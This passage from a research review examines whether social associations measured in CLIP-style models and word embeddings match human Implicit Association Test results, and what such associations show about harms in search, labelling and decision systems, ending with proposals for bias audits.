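| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Men's, women's names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
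| Science, arts | male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |

All eight directions match, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the signs were random. But the sizes in the two columns have a correlation of −0.14, so a strong association in people doesn't predict a strong one in GloVe.

The same paper found that, across 50 occupations, the strength of GloVe's association between a job title and women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States in 2015. An association in text can therefore reflect who does a job, regardless of anyone's attitude to it. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found a similar relation in every decade it examined. But Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, point out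 that the embeddings in that study also captured psychological bias beyond what the make-up of the workforce explains.

GloVe is itself a model, so these results depend on both how well the text matches people and how well the model matches the text. Caliskan and colleagues note that embeddings greatly amplify the signal in raw word counts. Counting words directly measures the text without a model. Porshnev and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Dermot Lynott and colleagues that did this for 16 IATs and found a strong correlation between bias in the counts and bias in people.

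Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, tested far more topics. They used about 200,000 responses to 95 IATs, including dogs versus cats, television versus books, and the Red Sox versus the Yankees. They tried to predict each IAT's average score from word2vec embeddings trained on news articles. The word embedding association test, without its division by the standard deviation, explained 13% of the variation in average scores between topics.

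Their own method explained 26%. It uses human ratings of how pleasant 13,915 words are, and works in three steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts a word's rating from the numbers in its embedding.
2. Apply the regression to the two things in an IAT, such as "dogs" and "cats", to estimate how pleasant each one is.
3. Subtract one estimate from the other.

This method explained 55% of the variation for IATs that used words, but only 12% for those that used pictures. The difference matters here because half of the modality settings for CLIP-style models have pictures as targets. Part of the difference arises because a text model can't process a photograph, so the researchers had to substitute a phrase such as "old people". When they added words that participants had suggested for the pictures, the variation explained across all 95 IATs rose from 26% to 32%.

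Porshnev and colleagues compared models with people on only one IAT, about gender and careers, but in much finer detail. They computed people's average response time for each pair of stimuli, then tested whether the distances between words in 675 variants of their 25 language models improved on a prediction of those times from country, word frequency and word length. About 48% of the variants did. The best correlation was 0.66 for a large language model and 0.60 for a word2vec model trained on television subtitles.

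These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because the researchers reported them without their signs. In most models, a larger distance between two words went with a slower response, as expected. In the large language models and GloVe, it went with a faster one, which isn't agreement in the ordinary sense because the order of the response times is reversed. Porshnev and colleagues suggest that this happens because large language models represent personal names differently from other words. But people responded faster to names, and names had smaller distances in the large models. That should have produced the expected sign, so the reversal remains unexplained.

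### Do CLIP-style models match people's judgements of faces?

The most detailed comparison of CLIP-style models with human responses concerns first impressions of faces. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) used 1,004 computer-generated faces from an existing collection. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, including visible ones such as hair colour and ones that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness.

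The researchers tested 43 models: OpenAI's nine, 29 that Mehdi Cherti and colleagues trained on LAION data, and five adapted to faces. To score a face for trustworthiness, they took its cosine similarity to "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and subtracted its similarity to "a photo of someone who is devious". They ranked all the faces by this score and correlated the ranking with a ranking based on people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the model and the raters put the faces in the same order.

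For 27 of Cherti's models, they could also compare three sizes of training dataset. Each size had nine models, with the same three architectures and the same three lengths of training. These are some of the average correlations:

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Old | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
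| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Electable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

According to the abstract, human-like impressions of invisible attributes such as trustworthiness and sexuality emerge only with the largest dataset. The table supports this for trustworthiness. But models trained on less data already matched people moderately well on who looks gay, smart or electable, and the largest dataset strengthened the agreement on sexuality. The faces don't show real people, so the models can't be detecting these qualities and can only reproduce the impressions people form from a face.

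Models matched people best on attributes where the raters agreed with one another. The correlation between the raters' agreement on an attribute and the models' match with people was between 0.72 and 0.76 in all three groups of models. In a regression, agreement among raters mattered far more than dataset size, and model size made no detectable difference. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that a model learns an impression to the extent that the society that produced its data shares it.

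This is plausible, but noise or visibility would produce the same pattern. When raters disagree, their average is less reliable, which limits how strongly anything can be expected to correlate with it. The expected ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so it is 0.9 for a reliability of 0.81 and only 0.5 for a reliability of 0.25. Visibility matters because people agree about who looks happy when a smile is easy to see, and an image encoder can easily detect a smile too. A better test would compare attributes that are equally visible and equally reliable but differ in how widely people share them.

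Models trained on more data also reproduced more of the relations between attributes, such as which impressions tend to go together. But people tended to rate cute faces as trustworthy, whereas the CLIP model the researchers examined linked trustworthiness with looking smart and happy. So a model's score on one attribute can be human-like but have a different basis.

The researchers also checked valence by comparing OASIS pictures with "a photo of something good" and "a photo of something bad". They correlated the difference between the two similarity scores with people's ratings of pleasantness. The correlations for OpenAI's nine models were between 0.67 and 0.78, so these models' scores largely agree with people's ratings, at least for pictures as different as a lake and a fire.

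### Explaining the reversed averages

On average across the 131 models, photographs of old people are closer to pleasantness than photographs of young people, whereas IAT participants favour the young. This is unlikely to be because the models fail to recognise age, since Cherti's larger models ranked faces by age much as people did. If the measurements are right, either the training captions also associate old people more with pleasantness, or the models' associations differ from those in the captions.

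**Photographs may portray old people more kindly than text does.** News articles discuss old age alongside illness, care and pensions, whereas families tend to write kind things under pictures of grandparents. This would explain why both settings with photographs favour the old. Researchers could check this by labelling the apparent age of the person in each picture and comparing the tone of the captions across ages.

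**Old people's names are rare.** Rarity could explain the results with names but not those with photographs. It is also a suspiciously flexible explanation, because Bhatia and Walasek used it to explain the opposite result. Their text model favoured "old people" over "young people", contrary to the human result, and they attributed this to the rarity of the phrases. The age tests that use text targets on CLIP-style models include only names, so adding group terms such as "old people" and "pensioners" would show whether the preference for the young depends on the names.

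**People write down what is unusual.** Suppose that 60% of photographs of young people and 40% of those of old people show someone laughing. If caption writers expect old people to be less cheerful, they might mention the laughter in 10% of the laughing old pictures but only 5% of the laughing young ones. The word "laughing" would then appear with 4% of all the old pictures and 3% of the young ones, so the expectation would make the captions link laughter more with the old. Wolfe and colleagues' results may include an example of this. Models trained on the largest dataset ranked faces by how Asian or Hispanic they looked almost as people did, with correlations of 0.82, but the correlation for "White" was zero, possibly because English captions seldom mention that someone is White. The correlation for "Black" was also fairly low, at 0.41, which is harder to explain this way.

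**The test itself may be the problem.** A few extra smiles in a small set of portraits could reverse the sign. Good results on OASIS pictures don't rule this out, since portraits differ far less in pleasantness than lakes and fires do. The number of pleasant and unpleasant words matters too. When Bhatia and Walasek used only the ten most pleasant and ten most unpleasant words in their list, the association test predicted human results poorly. Its predictions improved as they added more words. The tests on the 131 models used 25 of each.

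Kinder captions seem the most likely explanation for the age reversal, because it appears with both pleasant pictures and pleasant sentences. A fault in the test is more likely for race, because that reversal appears only with the pleasant sentences, and a change in wording has already reversed a race result in one of OpenAI's models. The counts of crime words in LAION-400M would push the race result in the same direction as people's, although captions about other things could outweigh them.

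### Whose associations are the standard?

The people in these comparisons are mostly Americans. The race figure comes from 26 White students in Seattle. The people who rated Wolfe and colleagues' faces reflected the US population, so most were White. The captions are mostly in English, but their writers live in many countries and never took an IAT. Porshnev and colleagues partly avoided this mismatch between test-takers and caption writers by keeping only participants from the United States and Britain for their English-language models.

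The best cross-national evidence concerns gender and careers. In a study described by Caliskan and Lewis, Molly Lewis and Gary Lupyan ran a word embedding association test in 25 languages and compared it with more than 650,000 IAT results from speakers of those languages. In 22 of the languages, the text associated men with careers and women with the home. The association was relatively weak among participants from Mexico and Sweden, and relatively strong among those from the Netherlands and Brazil. Speakers of languages with a stronger association in text tended to show a stronger one on the IAT, with a moderate correlation.

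An agreement rate would have missed nearly all of this, because the languages differed mainly in the strength of the association and seldom in its direction. The study measured a stereotype about roles rather than pleasantness, and its IAT participants chose to take the test online. Still, its design would suit CLIP-style models. Researchers could train one model on Dutch captions and another on Spanish ones, then test whether each model's associations are closer to those of people who speak its language. A single model trained on captions from around the world, such as MetaCLIP 2, would give less clear evidence because it blends the associations of many populations.

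The human standard also changes over time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Attitudes Improve for Sex and Race. Disability and Age?* reports on a study of more than 7 million tests in the United States. Over roughly a decade, implicit bias decreased for race and sexuality but stayed stable for age and disability. A weakening association keeps its direction until it reaches zero, so the decline doesn't yet undermine the reference direction for race. But it makes the 1998 race result a poor guide to the association's strength among the people who wrote more recent captions.

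### Do people learn their associations in the same way?

GloVe reproduced every IAT that Caliskan and colleagues tried, so they proposed a default explanation for human prejudice, which is that people may absorb it from the statistics of the language around them. They argue that anyone who offers a more complicated explanation for a prejudiced decision should first show that this simple one fails. Caliskan and Lewis call a version of the idea the causal embedding hypothesis, which holds that people use the co-occurrence of words to form associations, whatever the mechanism.

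Several findings make this plausible. Eight-month-old babies can find the boundaries between words in continuous speech by tracking which sounds occur together, so people have the necessary ability early on. Gender stereotypes also appear in the language children encounter. A study of popular books for young children found them in the statistics of the text, and they were stronger than in comparable fiction for adults. A later study of speech and media for children found them about as strong as in material for adults.

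Further evidence comes from words that nobody has a reason to be prejudiced against. As Apsel and Jones explain, people rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" often appears near words such as "damage" and "illness", and "restore" near "peace" and "health". On implicit tests, people respond to "cause" as if it were unpleasant and to "restore" as if it were pleasant. Learning from the surrounding words explains these responses much better than hidden hostility to the word "cause" does.

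Bhatia and Walasek also found that text predicts implicit attitudes better than it predicts the attitudes people report. Their estimates from text explained 26% of the variation in IAT results, but at most 13% of the variation in any of 11 self-report measures. Participants' stated preferences explained 24% of the variation in IAT results on their own and 41% when combined with the estimates from text, so text contains information about IAT results that stated preferences don't.

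The most obvious objection is that the influence could run from people to text, since people with prejudices also write the text. Caliskan and Lewis consider this almost certainly true but compatible with their hypothesis. The world can also shape both people's associations and what they write. If most nurses that people meet are women, people will associate nursing with women and write about nurses as "she", even if nobody learns the association from reading.

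In *The associations in our heads belong to us*, Nosek and Hansen report seven studies that asked 107,709 participants about their own attitudes and their knowledge of their culture's attitudes. IAT results were related to cultural knowledge, but people's own attitudes accounted for that relation. This fits poorly with the view that the IAT merely records exposure to a culture. It doesn't directly contradict Bhatia and Walasek, because their 95 averages show which topics produce strong associations but can't explain why one person scores higher than another.

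Co-occurrence may also be the wrong kind of regularity to measure. "Doctors cure disease" puts doctors next to disease, but readers don't conclude that doctors are unpleasant. Bao (2024) reproduced IAT findings in 12 versions of the language model BERT with a test based on whole statements, and interprets this as evidence that language stores associations as propositions, which specify how two things are related, rather than as bare links between words. People could still learn such propositions from text, but counts of neighbouring words would then be only a rough measure of what they learn.

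CLIP-style models add little to the case that people learn their associations from language. They train on hundreds of millions of captions, far more than anyone reads, so their success shows that the information is in the captions, but not that people use it. Image models trained without captions also separated flowers from insects, so an association in the same direction can arise without them. If captions do favour the old, people must have got their preference for the young from elsewhere, such as other text or direct experience. Experiments that change what people read or hear and then measure their associations would be much better evidence, but Caliskan and Lewis found that surprisingly little work had tested the hypothesis directly.

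## What does agreement with human associations show about harm?

Agreement with human associations is weak evidence of harm. A CLIP-style model can share a harmless association with people, such as flowers with pleasantness, and it can harm people through an association opposite to the human one. Harm also depends heavily on how a system uses the embeddings. Their associations carry over almost directly to a simple similarity search, but researchers have found no consistent link between these associations and bias in systems where a language model interprets the embeddings. IAT scores have a similar limitation, since they predict people's behavior only weakly.

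### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

A system causes a harm of allocation when it gives some people less of something valuable, such as job interviews, loans or high placement in search results. It causes a harm of representation when it portrays a group as inferior or dangerous, even if no one loses an opportunity. For example, a photo service that labels a customer's portrait "criminal" causes a harm of representation. There is also a harm of allocation if a shop's camera applies that label and a guard turns the customer away.

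A positive effect size d is not enough to establish either a harm of allocation or a harm of representation. To establish a harm of allocation, a researcher has to find a decision that depends on the embeddings, compare people who are alike in everything relevant to it, and show that members of one group get worse outcomes. Users never see the cosine similarities on which d is based, so to establish a harm of representation, a researcher needs an output that people do see and a reason to think that it demeans a group or strengthens prejudice.

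The same d can also have very different consequences. Suppose that a website holds equal numbers of portraits of two groups and ranks them all by how much closer they lie to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The effect size is 0.25, about the average race result in the 131 models. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the website selects these shares of each group:

| Portraits selected | Favoured group | Other group | Ratio |
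|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Top tenth | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
| Top hundredth | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.51 |

*Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) explains the "four-fifths rule", which US courts have long used. If a protected group gets a favourable outcome less than 80% as often as another group, a court can consider whether this is illegal discrimination. The website would just meet that standard if it selected half of the portraits, but would clearly miss it if it selected a tenth.

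But websites usually rank people for queries such as "nurse" or "friendly face" rather than by pleasantness, and these queries have their own associations with each group. The real gap could be smaller or larger than the one in the table, and d for valence doesn't show which.

### Agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary

The tests on flowers and instruments produce the strongest agreement with people, but a model that places wasps near unpleasant words harms no one. Some human-like associations are useful. For example, a program that hides violent pictures from children works better if its encoder separates weapons from musical instruments.

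Even an association about people can be useful. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, point out that a model with no such associations might be unable to detect stereotypes. A content moderation program can recognise a racist cartoon only if it represents the stereotype in the cartoon. A system would cause harm if it applied that stereotype to a person.

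An agreement rate also doesn't show whether an association helps or hurts someone, because the same association can do either in different settings. If a model links a surname with poverty, a person with that name might lose points when applying for a job but gain them when applying for free legal help.

Models may cause harm through age associations that disagree with human ones. IAT participants favour the young, while the 131 models on average place photographs of old people closer to pleasantness. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which CLIP associated images of young people with criminality. A false label of "criminal" harms a teenager even though a test would count an association against young people as disagreement with humans. If a developer reversed every human-like association in a model, the agreement rate would fall to zero, but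 the model would favour old people over young and men over women.

A model can also harm two groups about equally, in which case d would be close to zero. One of the models that Birhane and colleagues tested labelled nearly all Black men and most White men "criminal". The label insults both groups, and that matters as well as the gap between them. Other groups are missing from the count because nobody ran the corresponding test.

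### Carry-over to image and text search

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that associations affect a model's output. The researchers tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2, a related model from Salesforce, on six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. Across 114 analyses, the average correlation between association scores and search results was 0.83.

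In one of the eight experiments, the researchers used 1,000 portraits per group. They started from a standard collection of 597 photographs and blended faces within each group to produce more. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Compute each portrait's score on the single-category association test, using the 25 most pleasant and 25 least pleasant words in the NRC-VAD list.
2. Use the portrait as a search query and retrieve the 500 nearest sentences, such as "This is the word happy."
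3. Average the human pleasantness ratings of the words in those sentences.
4. Within each group, correlate the portraits' association scores with these averages.

The two measures overlap heavily. Both use the cosine similarities between the same portrait and sentences from the same list, and both use the same human ratings to decide which words are pleasant. A small invented example has two pleasant words, each rated 0.9, and two unpleasant ones, each rated 0.1:

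| Portrait | happy | lovely | toxic | murder | Pleasant minus unpleasant | Average rating of the two nearest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.1 |

The portraits are in the same order in the last two columns because both columns are calculated from the same four similarities. In the real experiment the orders could differ, since the score uses only 50 words and the search covers about 20,000. A high correlation therefore shows that the 50 extreme words represent the rest of the list well. This is a useful check on the association test, but it is not independent evidence that the test predicts harm.

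Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the relationship "is not trivial" because its strength differs between groups. When BLIP-2 was used to search for pictures with phrases that named a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. These differences show that the result isn't a mathematical identity, but they may have a simple statistical cause. If all the phrases for one group have nearly the same association score, small random variations will change their order and lower the correlation, even if the search uses the scores in the same way for every group.

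The researchers instead suggest that the models learned less about Black and Asian men because books mention them less often than White men. In another experiment, the correlation was low for White women, and the researchers suggest this is because writers usually say "women" when they mean White women. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results and did not test them.

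Of the 114 analyses, 42 are baselines that don't measure bias. Six of these compare the pleasantness of ordinary pictures and words, and 36 check whether a model finds the right group. Without them, the average falls only slightly, to about 0.82.

A more serious limitation is that the correlations compare items within a group. Among photographs of Black women, for example, those with lower association scores tend to retrieve less pleasant words, but this doesn't show that Black women's photographs retrieve less pleasant words than White women's. The researchers did compare the groups' association scores, and Black women had the lowest (−1.43) and Asian women the highest (1.21). These scores are standardised, so a negative number means below the average of the groups, not closer to unpleasant words. Showing that the retrieved words differ in the same way would require comparing their average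 ratings across groups.

Ghate and colleagues also warn that larger models pass on more bias. In the portrait experiment, the correlation for White women rose from 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model to 0.88 in the larger one. But the correlation also rose from 0.80 to as much as 0.88 in the valence baseline, which doesn't compare social groups. The larger model probably just represents pleasantness more consistently.

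Despite these limits, the basic conclusion is sound for systems that use cosine similarity directly, because the association directly affects the result. A search engine that ranks photographs by their similarity to the word "toxic" will rank one group's photographs higher if the model places them closer to that word. However, the experiment's sentences are artificial, and its results are little help in estimating how often real users would see a demeaning result.

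### When a language model interprets the embeddings

In chat systems that accept pictures, a small network passes the encoder's output to a language model, which writes the answer. Ramos and colleagues tested whether bias in the encoder predicts bias in the answers.

They started with the 29 models that Mehdi Cherti and colleagues had trained on LAION data. To keep general ability similar, they selected ten with accuracies between 60% and 65%. They connected each model's encoder to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, and trained only the small network between them. They used the same captioned pictures, questions and answers to train all ten systems.

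The researchers measured the encoders' bias by how unevenly an encoder matched pictures of different groups with their correct captions, and by how unevenly groups appeared among the 1,000 faces nearest to a description such as "a smart person". For the complete systems, they measured how much the quality of answers and captions differed between groups, and how far a person's apparent gender or skin tone influenced the wording.

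They then computed 28 correlations across the ten models. The strongest was 0.61, between an encoder's bias by ethnicity and its system's bias by skin tone, and even this was not significant (p = 0.06). Most of the others were weak, and none of the measures showed a consistent pattern.

With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it about three times in ten, so a single failure to find a link would be weak evidence against one. But if all 28 true correlations were that strong, at least a few should have reached significance, even though the measures overlap. The results are good evidence against a strong and general link, but they can't rule out a weak link or one limited to a particular kind of bias.

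Ramos and colleagues explain the result by convergence. Because the language model stays fixed, each small network has to learn to produce input that this language model can use. The researchers measured how similarly two models arrange the same pictures, and the average similarity rose from 0.940 before the additional training to 0.994 afterwards. The models had become so alike that the remaining differences in bias could be mostly random.

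They conclude that bias in the original encoder is "largely irrelevant" to bias in the finished system. That conclusion is too strong, because neither a correlation across models nor a comparison of training datasets can detect the effect of an association that all the models share. If all ten encoders placed one group equally close to unpleasant things, every finished system could describe that group less favorably without any correlation appearing.

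The study also didn't measure valence, so it can't show whether the associations behind the agreement rate affect captions. A direct test would be to give each finished system matched portraits of people from different groups and compare the tone of its descriptions.

Ramos and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky in which bias from a vision model's original training persisted only if the data used to train it for a new task was scarce or biased. A developer with plenty of balanced data may therefore be able to weaken an association that a simple image search would pass on unchanged.

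### When measures of bias disagree

A high d can be a sign of a capable model. When Ghate and colleagues combined the four modality settings, the correlation between general accuracy and d was 0.56 for flowers and insects and 0.78 for instruments and weapons. Accuracy therefore statistically accounts for about 31% and 61% of the variation in d.

In the abstract, Ghate and colleagues present such correlations as a sign that developers who optimise for performance also amplify "representational biases". The results for objects don't support this concern, since a stronger association between violins and pleasantness isn't harmful. For gender, more accurate models favoured women less in two modality settings. Ghate and colleagues describe this as a shift towards a different stereotype, but the average association in both settings still favours women. If a model's d is positive, a fall towards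 zero means a smaller difference between its associations for men and women, which most people would call less bias.

Other tests of bias can rank models quite differently. DFN, the dataset family with the highest coefficient for d (0.608), includes the data behind some of the best results in the July 2026 study of 194 models by Sarridis and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group a model handles worst, typically blond men in the celebrity photographs of CelebA. These are averages for some of the training datasets:

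| Training data | General accuracy | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| WebLI-10B | 75.9% | 84.7% | 63.2% |
| LAION-400M | 67.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| OpenAI's data | 65.2% | 70.6% | 48.7% |
| YFCC-15M | 33.5% | 41.6% | 47.4% |

DFN-5B has the best result on CelebA of all datasets with at least three models, but DFN-2B is well down the list. The regression on d combined the DFN datasets into one family, so the two studies can't show that a particular dataset is worst on one measure and best on the other. YFCC-15M, a clearer case, had the second-lowest coefficient for d of the ten families, yet models trained on it did badly for the worst-treated group. They also did badly in general, and a model that recognises little will have weak associations as well as poor accuracy.

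These results are compatible because worst-group accuracy and d measure different things. A model could recognise blond hair equally well in everyone and still place women closer than men to pleasant words. Another could have no association between gender and pleasantness but often miss blond hair in men. The second would be worse for searching photos by hair colour, and the first might be worse for searching for "a good person".

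UrbanCars tests a different kind of error and doesn't involve people. Its pictures show cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds with another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A model has to identify the type of car even when the background and the object are both misleading. General accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 with the worst-group result on CelebA but only 0.27 with the worst-group result on UrbanCars. Two models with almost the same general accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

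Both tests measure a model's reliance on misleading clues, but different models often do best on each. Only six of the 194 models were among the best 20 on both, compared with about two expected by chance. There is even less reason to expect a test of pleasantness to identify the model that will treat people best in a given task.

### Associations and decisions in language models

Researchers have compared associations with decisions most directly in language models, which work differently from CLIP-style models but raise the same question. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite.

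The study measured the association by giving each model only a surname and asking it to divide 100 points among levels of school or university prestige. Seven of the eight models gave elite names significantly more high-prestige points than common names. The difference ranged from 6 points in GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Elite names also scored higher than other rare names in all eight models, so rarity can't explain the result.

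The study measured decisions with 192 invented profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The models scored each profile once with an elite surname and once with a common one, with the same evidence both times. The score differences were tiny, and for five models they fell within a margin set in advance, a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Gemini had the strongest association, but its average scores differed by only 0.01 points.

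Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this correlation alone is almost no evidence either way. A correlation would also have been hard to find because nearly all the decision effects were close to zero. The stronger finding is that several models had a large association but almost no difference in their decisions.

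The applications contained clear evidence, and the main version of the task specified how to weigh it. A real employer might supply less information, which would leave more room for a stereotype. In the study's version without explicit weights, the differences weren't significant after correction for the number of tests. Abdullah X had also planned to repeat some runs and test the prompts in English, but cancelled both when the project exceeded its $6.75 budget.

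Bai and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4. They asked it to pair words with groups and then make a related decision. The odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were 2.68 times as high for each one-unit increase in the association score, which runs from −1 to 1. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, meaning no association, it would be about 73% at the maximum score of 1.

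Two features of the experiment make a strong link between GPT-4's word pairs and its decisions more likely. GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairs were still part of its input when it made the decision. The decisions also closely resembled the association test. In one, GPT-4 was given a Black child and a White child and had to choose which should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may limit how well the results apply to real decisions. When they asked GPT-4 about one person at a time instead of asking it to compare two, its answers were less biased.

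They also tested association scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models, because GPT-4's own embeddings were not public. These scores predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than its word pairs did. This is a reason to be cautious about embedding tests in general, although the mismatch between the models could explain part of the difference.

The results of the language-model studies and the search experiment are consistent if measured associations carry over more strongly to outcomes that more closely resemble the test. Carry-over was strong when a search used the same similarities and ratings as the test, and when a decision consisted of assigning pleasant and unpleasant words to people. It was hard to detect when a model had to judge an application on detailed evidence. Zero-shot classification with a CLIP-style model is closer to the search, because the model uses only the similarities.

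### How well do IAT scores predict what people do?

Even in people, an implicit association is only modest evidence of harmful behavior. Psychologists have pooled many studies to estimate how strongly IAT scores correlate with actions and judgements. A 2009 review by Greenwald and colleagues covered topics from race to consumer choices. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) reviewed only studies on race and ethnicity, while *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered behavior towards many kinds of social group. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared the IAT with three alternatives on 250 outcomes.

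| Review | Scope | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues (2009) | all topics | 0.27 |
| Greenwald and colleagues (2009) | Black and White people | 0.24 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Black and White people | 0.15 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | social groups, standard IAT | 0.10 |
| *A Comparative Investigation* | 250 outcomes | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.10 means that IAT scores account for about 1% of the differences in people's behavior. Oswald and colleagues concluded that the test "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom". Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (2019) quotes a similar conclusion from an earlier critique by Hart Blanton and colleagues.

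Greenwald and colleagues replied in 2015 that most of the gap between 0.24 and 0.15 came from the choice of studies. The critics had included results for which no theory predicted a correlation, such as 33 on behavior towards White people alone, where the average was about zero. Under the 2009 review's selection rules, the critics' data gave 0.20 for race. Both choices are defensible, since the broader selection also shows where the test predicts nothing.

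Kurdi and colleagues had by far the most data, with 36,071 participants. Two of the IAT's leading proponents, Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, were on the team, so hostility to the test can't explain the low average. The correlation varied across settings, and they expect 90% of true values to lie between −0.14 and 0.32. They also found that most of the studies were too small. Half had 40 participants or fewer, which is enough to reliably detect only correlations above about 0.43.

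The correlation between IAT scores and behavior was much higher when the test matched the behavior. It averaged 0.37 in 13 studies that used a standard IAT with strongly contrasting words, compared behavior towards two groups, and had the test and the behavior measure closely related things. It averaged 0.02 in six studies that scored low on these features. People and models therefore show a similar pattern, although the reasons may differ.

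Proponents argue that even small correlations matter when many people are affected. Greenwald and colleagues applied a correlation of 0.15 to New York's police. They estimated that the gap between stops of Black and White residents would shrink by almost 10,000 a year if every officer had a low IAT score instead of a high one. This estimate assumes that a lower score would cause officers to behave differently, which a correlation can't establish.

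They also note that the four-fifths rule corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.11 when the two groups are equally large and half of all people get the favorable outcome. The comparison is misleading because that correlation is between a person's group and the outcome they receive, while the reviews correlate decision-makers' IAT scores with their behavior. Decision-makers could discriminate strongly even if their IAT scores didn't predict which of them discriminate most.

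Small disadvantages can also add up over a lifetime. If members of one group pass each of 25 independent checks with a probability of 99%, and members of another with 98%, then 78% of the first group and 60% of the second will pass all of them. The gap grows from 1 percentage point on each check to about 17 across all 25.

If 25 companies use the same encoder to check the same photograph, all 25 will get the same result. The gap between the groups stays at one percentage point, but the people who fail are rejected by all 25 companies. Unlike one person's prejudice, which affects only the people they deal with, a widely used model can exclude the same people repeatedly.

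Greenwald and colleagues warn against using the IAT to identify people who are likely to discriminate, because it is too unreliable and its correlations with behavior are too small. Similar caution applies to choosing between models by their d. A model's score is exactly repeatable on the same stimuli, but its link to behavior is also uncertain.

### What an audit should add for a given use

An audit should start from what the system will do and who could lose by it. An association test can help to decide where to look, and the audit then has to measure the outcome itself:

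| Use | Possible harm | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Image search | a group appears too often for insulting queries, or too rarely for flattering ones | each group's share of the top results, compared with its share of the collection |
| Automatic labels | false labels such as "criminal" | how often each group receives each harmful label at the threshold in use |
| Captions and answers about pictures | demeaning or inaccurate descriptions | tone and accuracy for matched portraits |
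| Selection of training data | some people's pictures disappear from later models | pass rates for equally good image-caption pairs |
| Ranking of applicants | lost jobs or places | scores for identical applications with different names or photographs |

The audit should test the complete system with its real prompts, thresholds and later training, since each of these can weaken or strengthen an association. It should also use pictures like those the system will receive. When Ramos and colleagues sorted photographs by content, the encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. The ranking by overall bias was unrelated to the ranking for sports pictures, with a correlation of −0.01. Some of these subsets may have held little more than 100 pictures, so chance probably explains part of the difference, but a low overall bias score doesn't guarantee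 low bias in a particular use.

Matched comparisons are the best way to isolate the influence of a person's group. For ranking applicants, this means changing only the name or photograph on an application. For search and labelling, where a photograph is the whole input, it means comparing edited portraits of the same person. Tests should also check for problems in groups that are absent from the standard association tests, and for combinations such as Black women, because an average over all women can hide a problem specific to them.

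The developer should also decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then test whether the measured difference is reliably smaller than that margin, as Abdullah X did. The right margin depends on the use, since a difference that hardly matters in a holiday photo search could be unacceptable in a system that alerts the police.

Auditing a system for harmful labels usually requires many more pictures than an association test. If a system gives a harmful label to 8% of one group and 12% of another, an audit needs about 880 photographs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while the standard race and age tests use six. If the label is rarer, detecting the same proportional difference requires even more.

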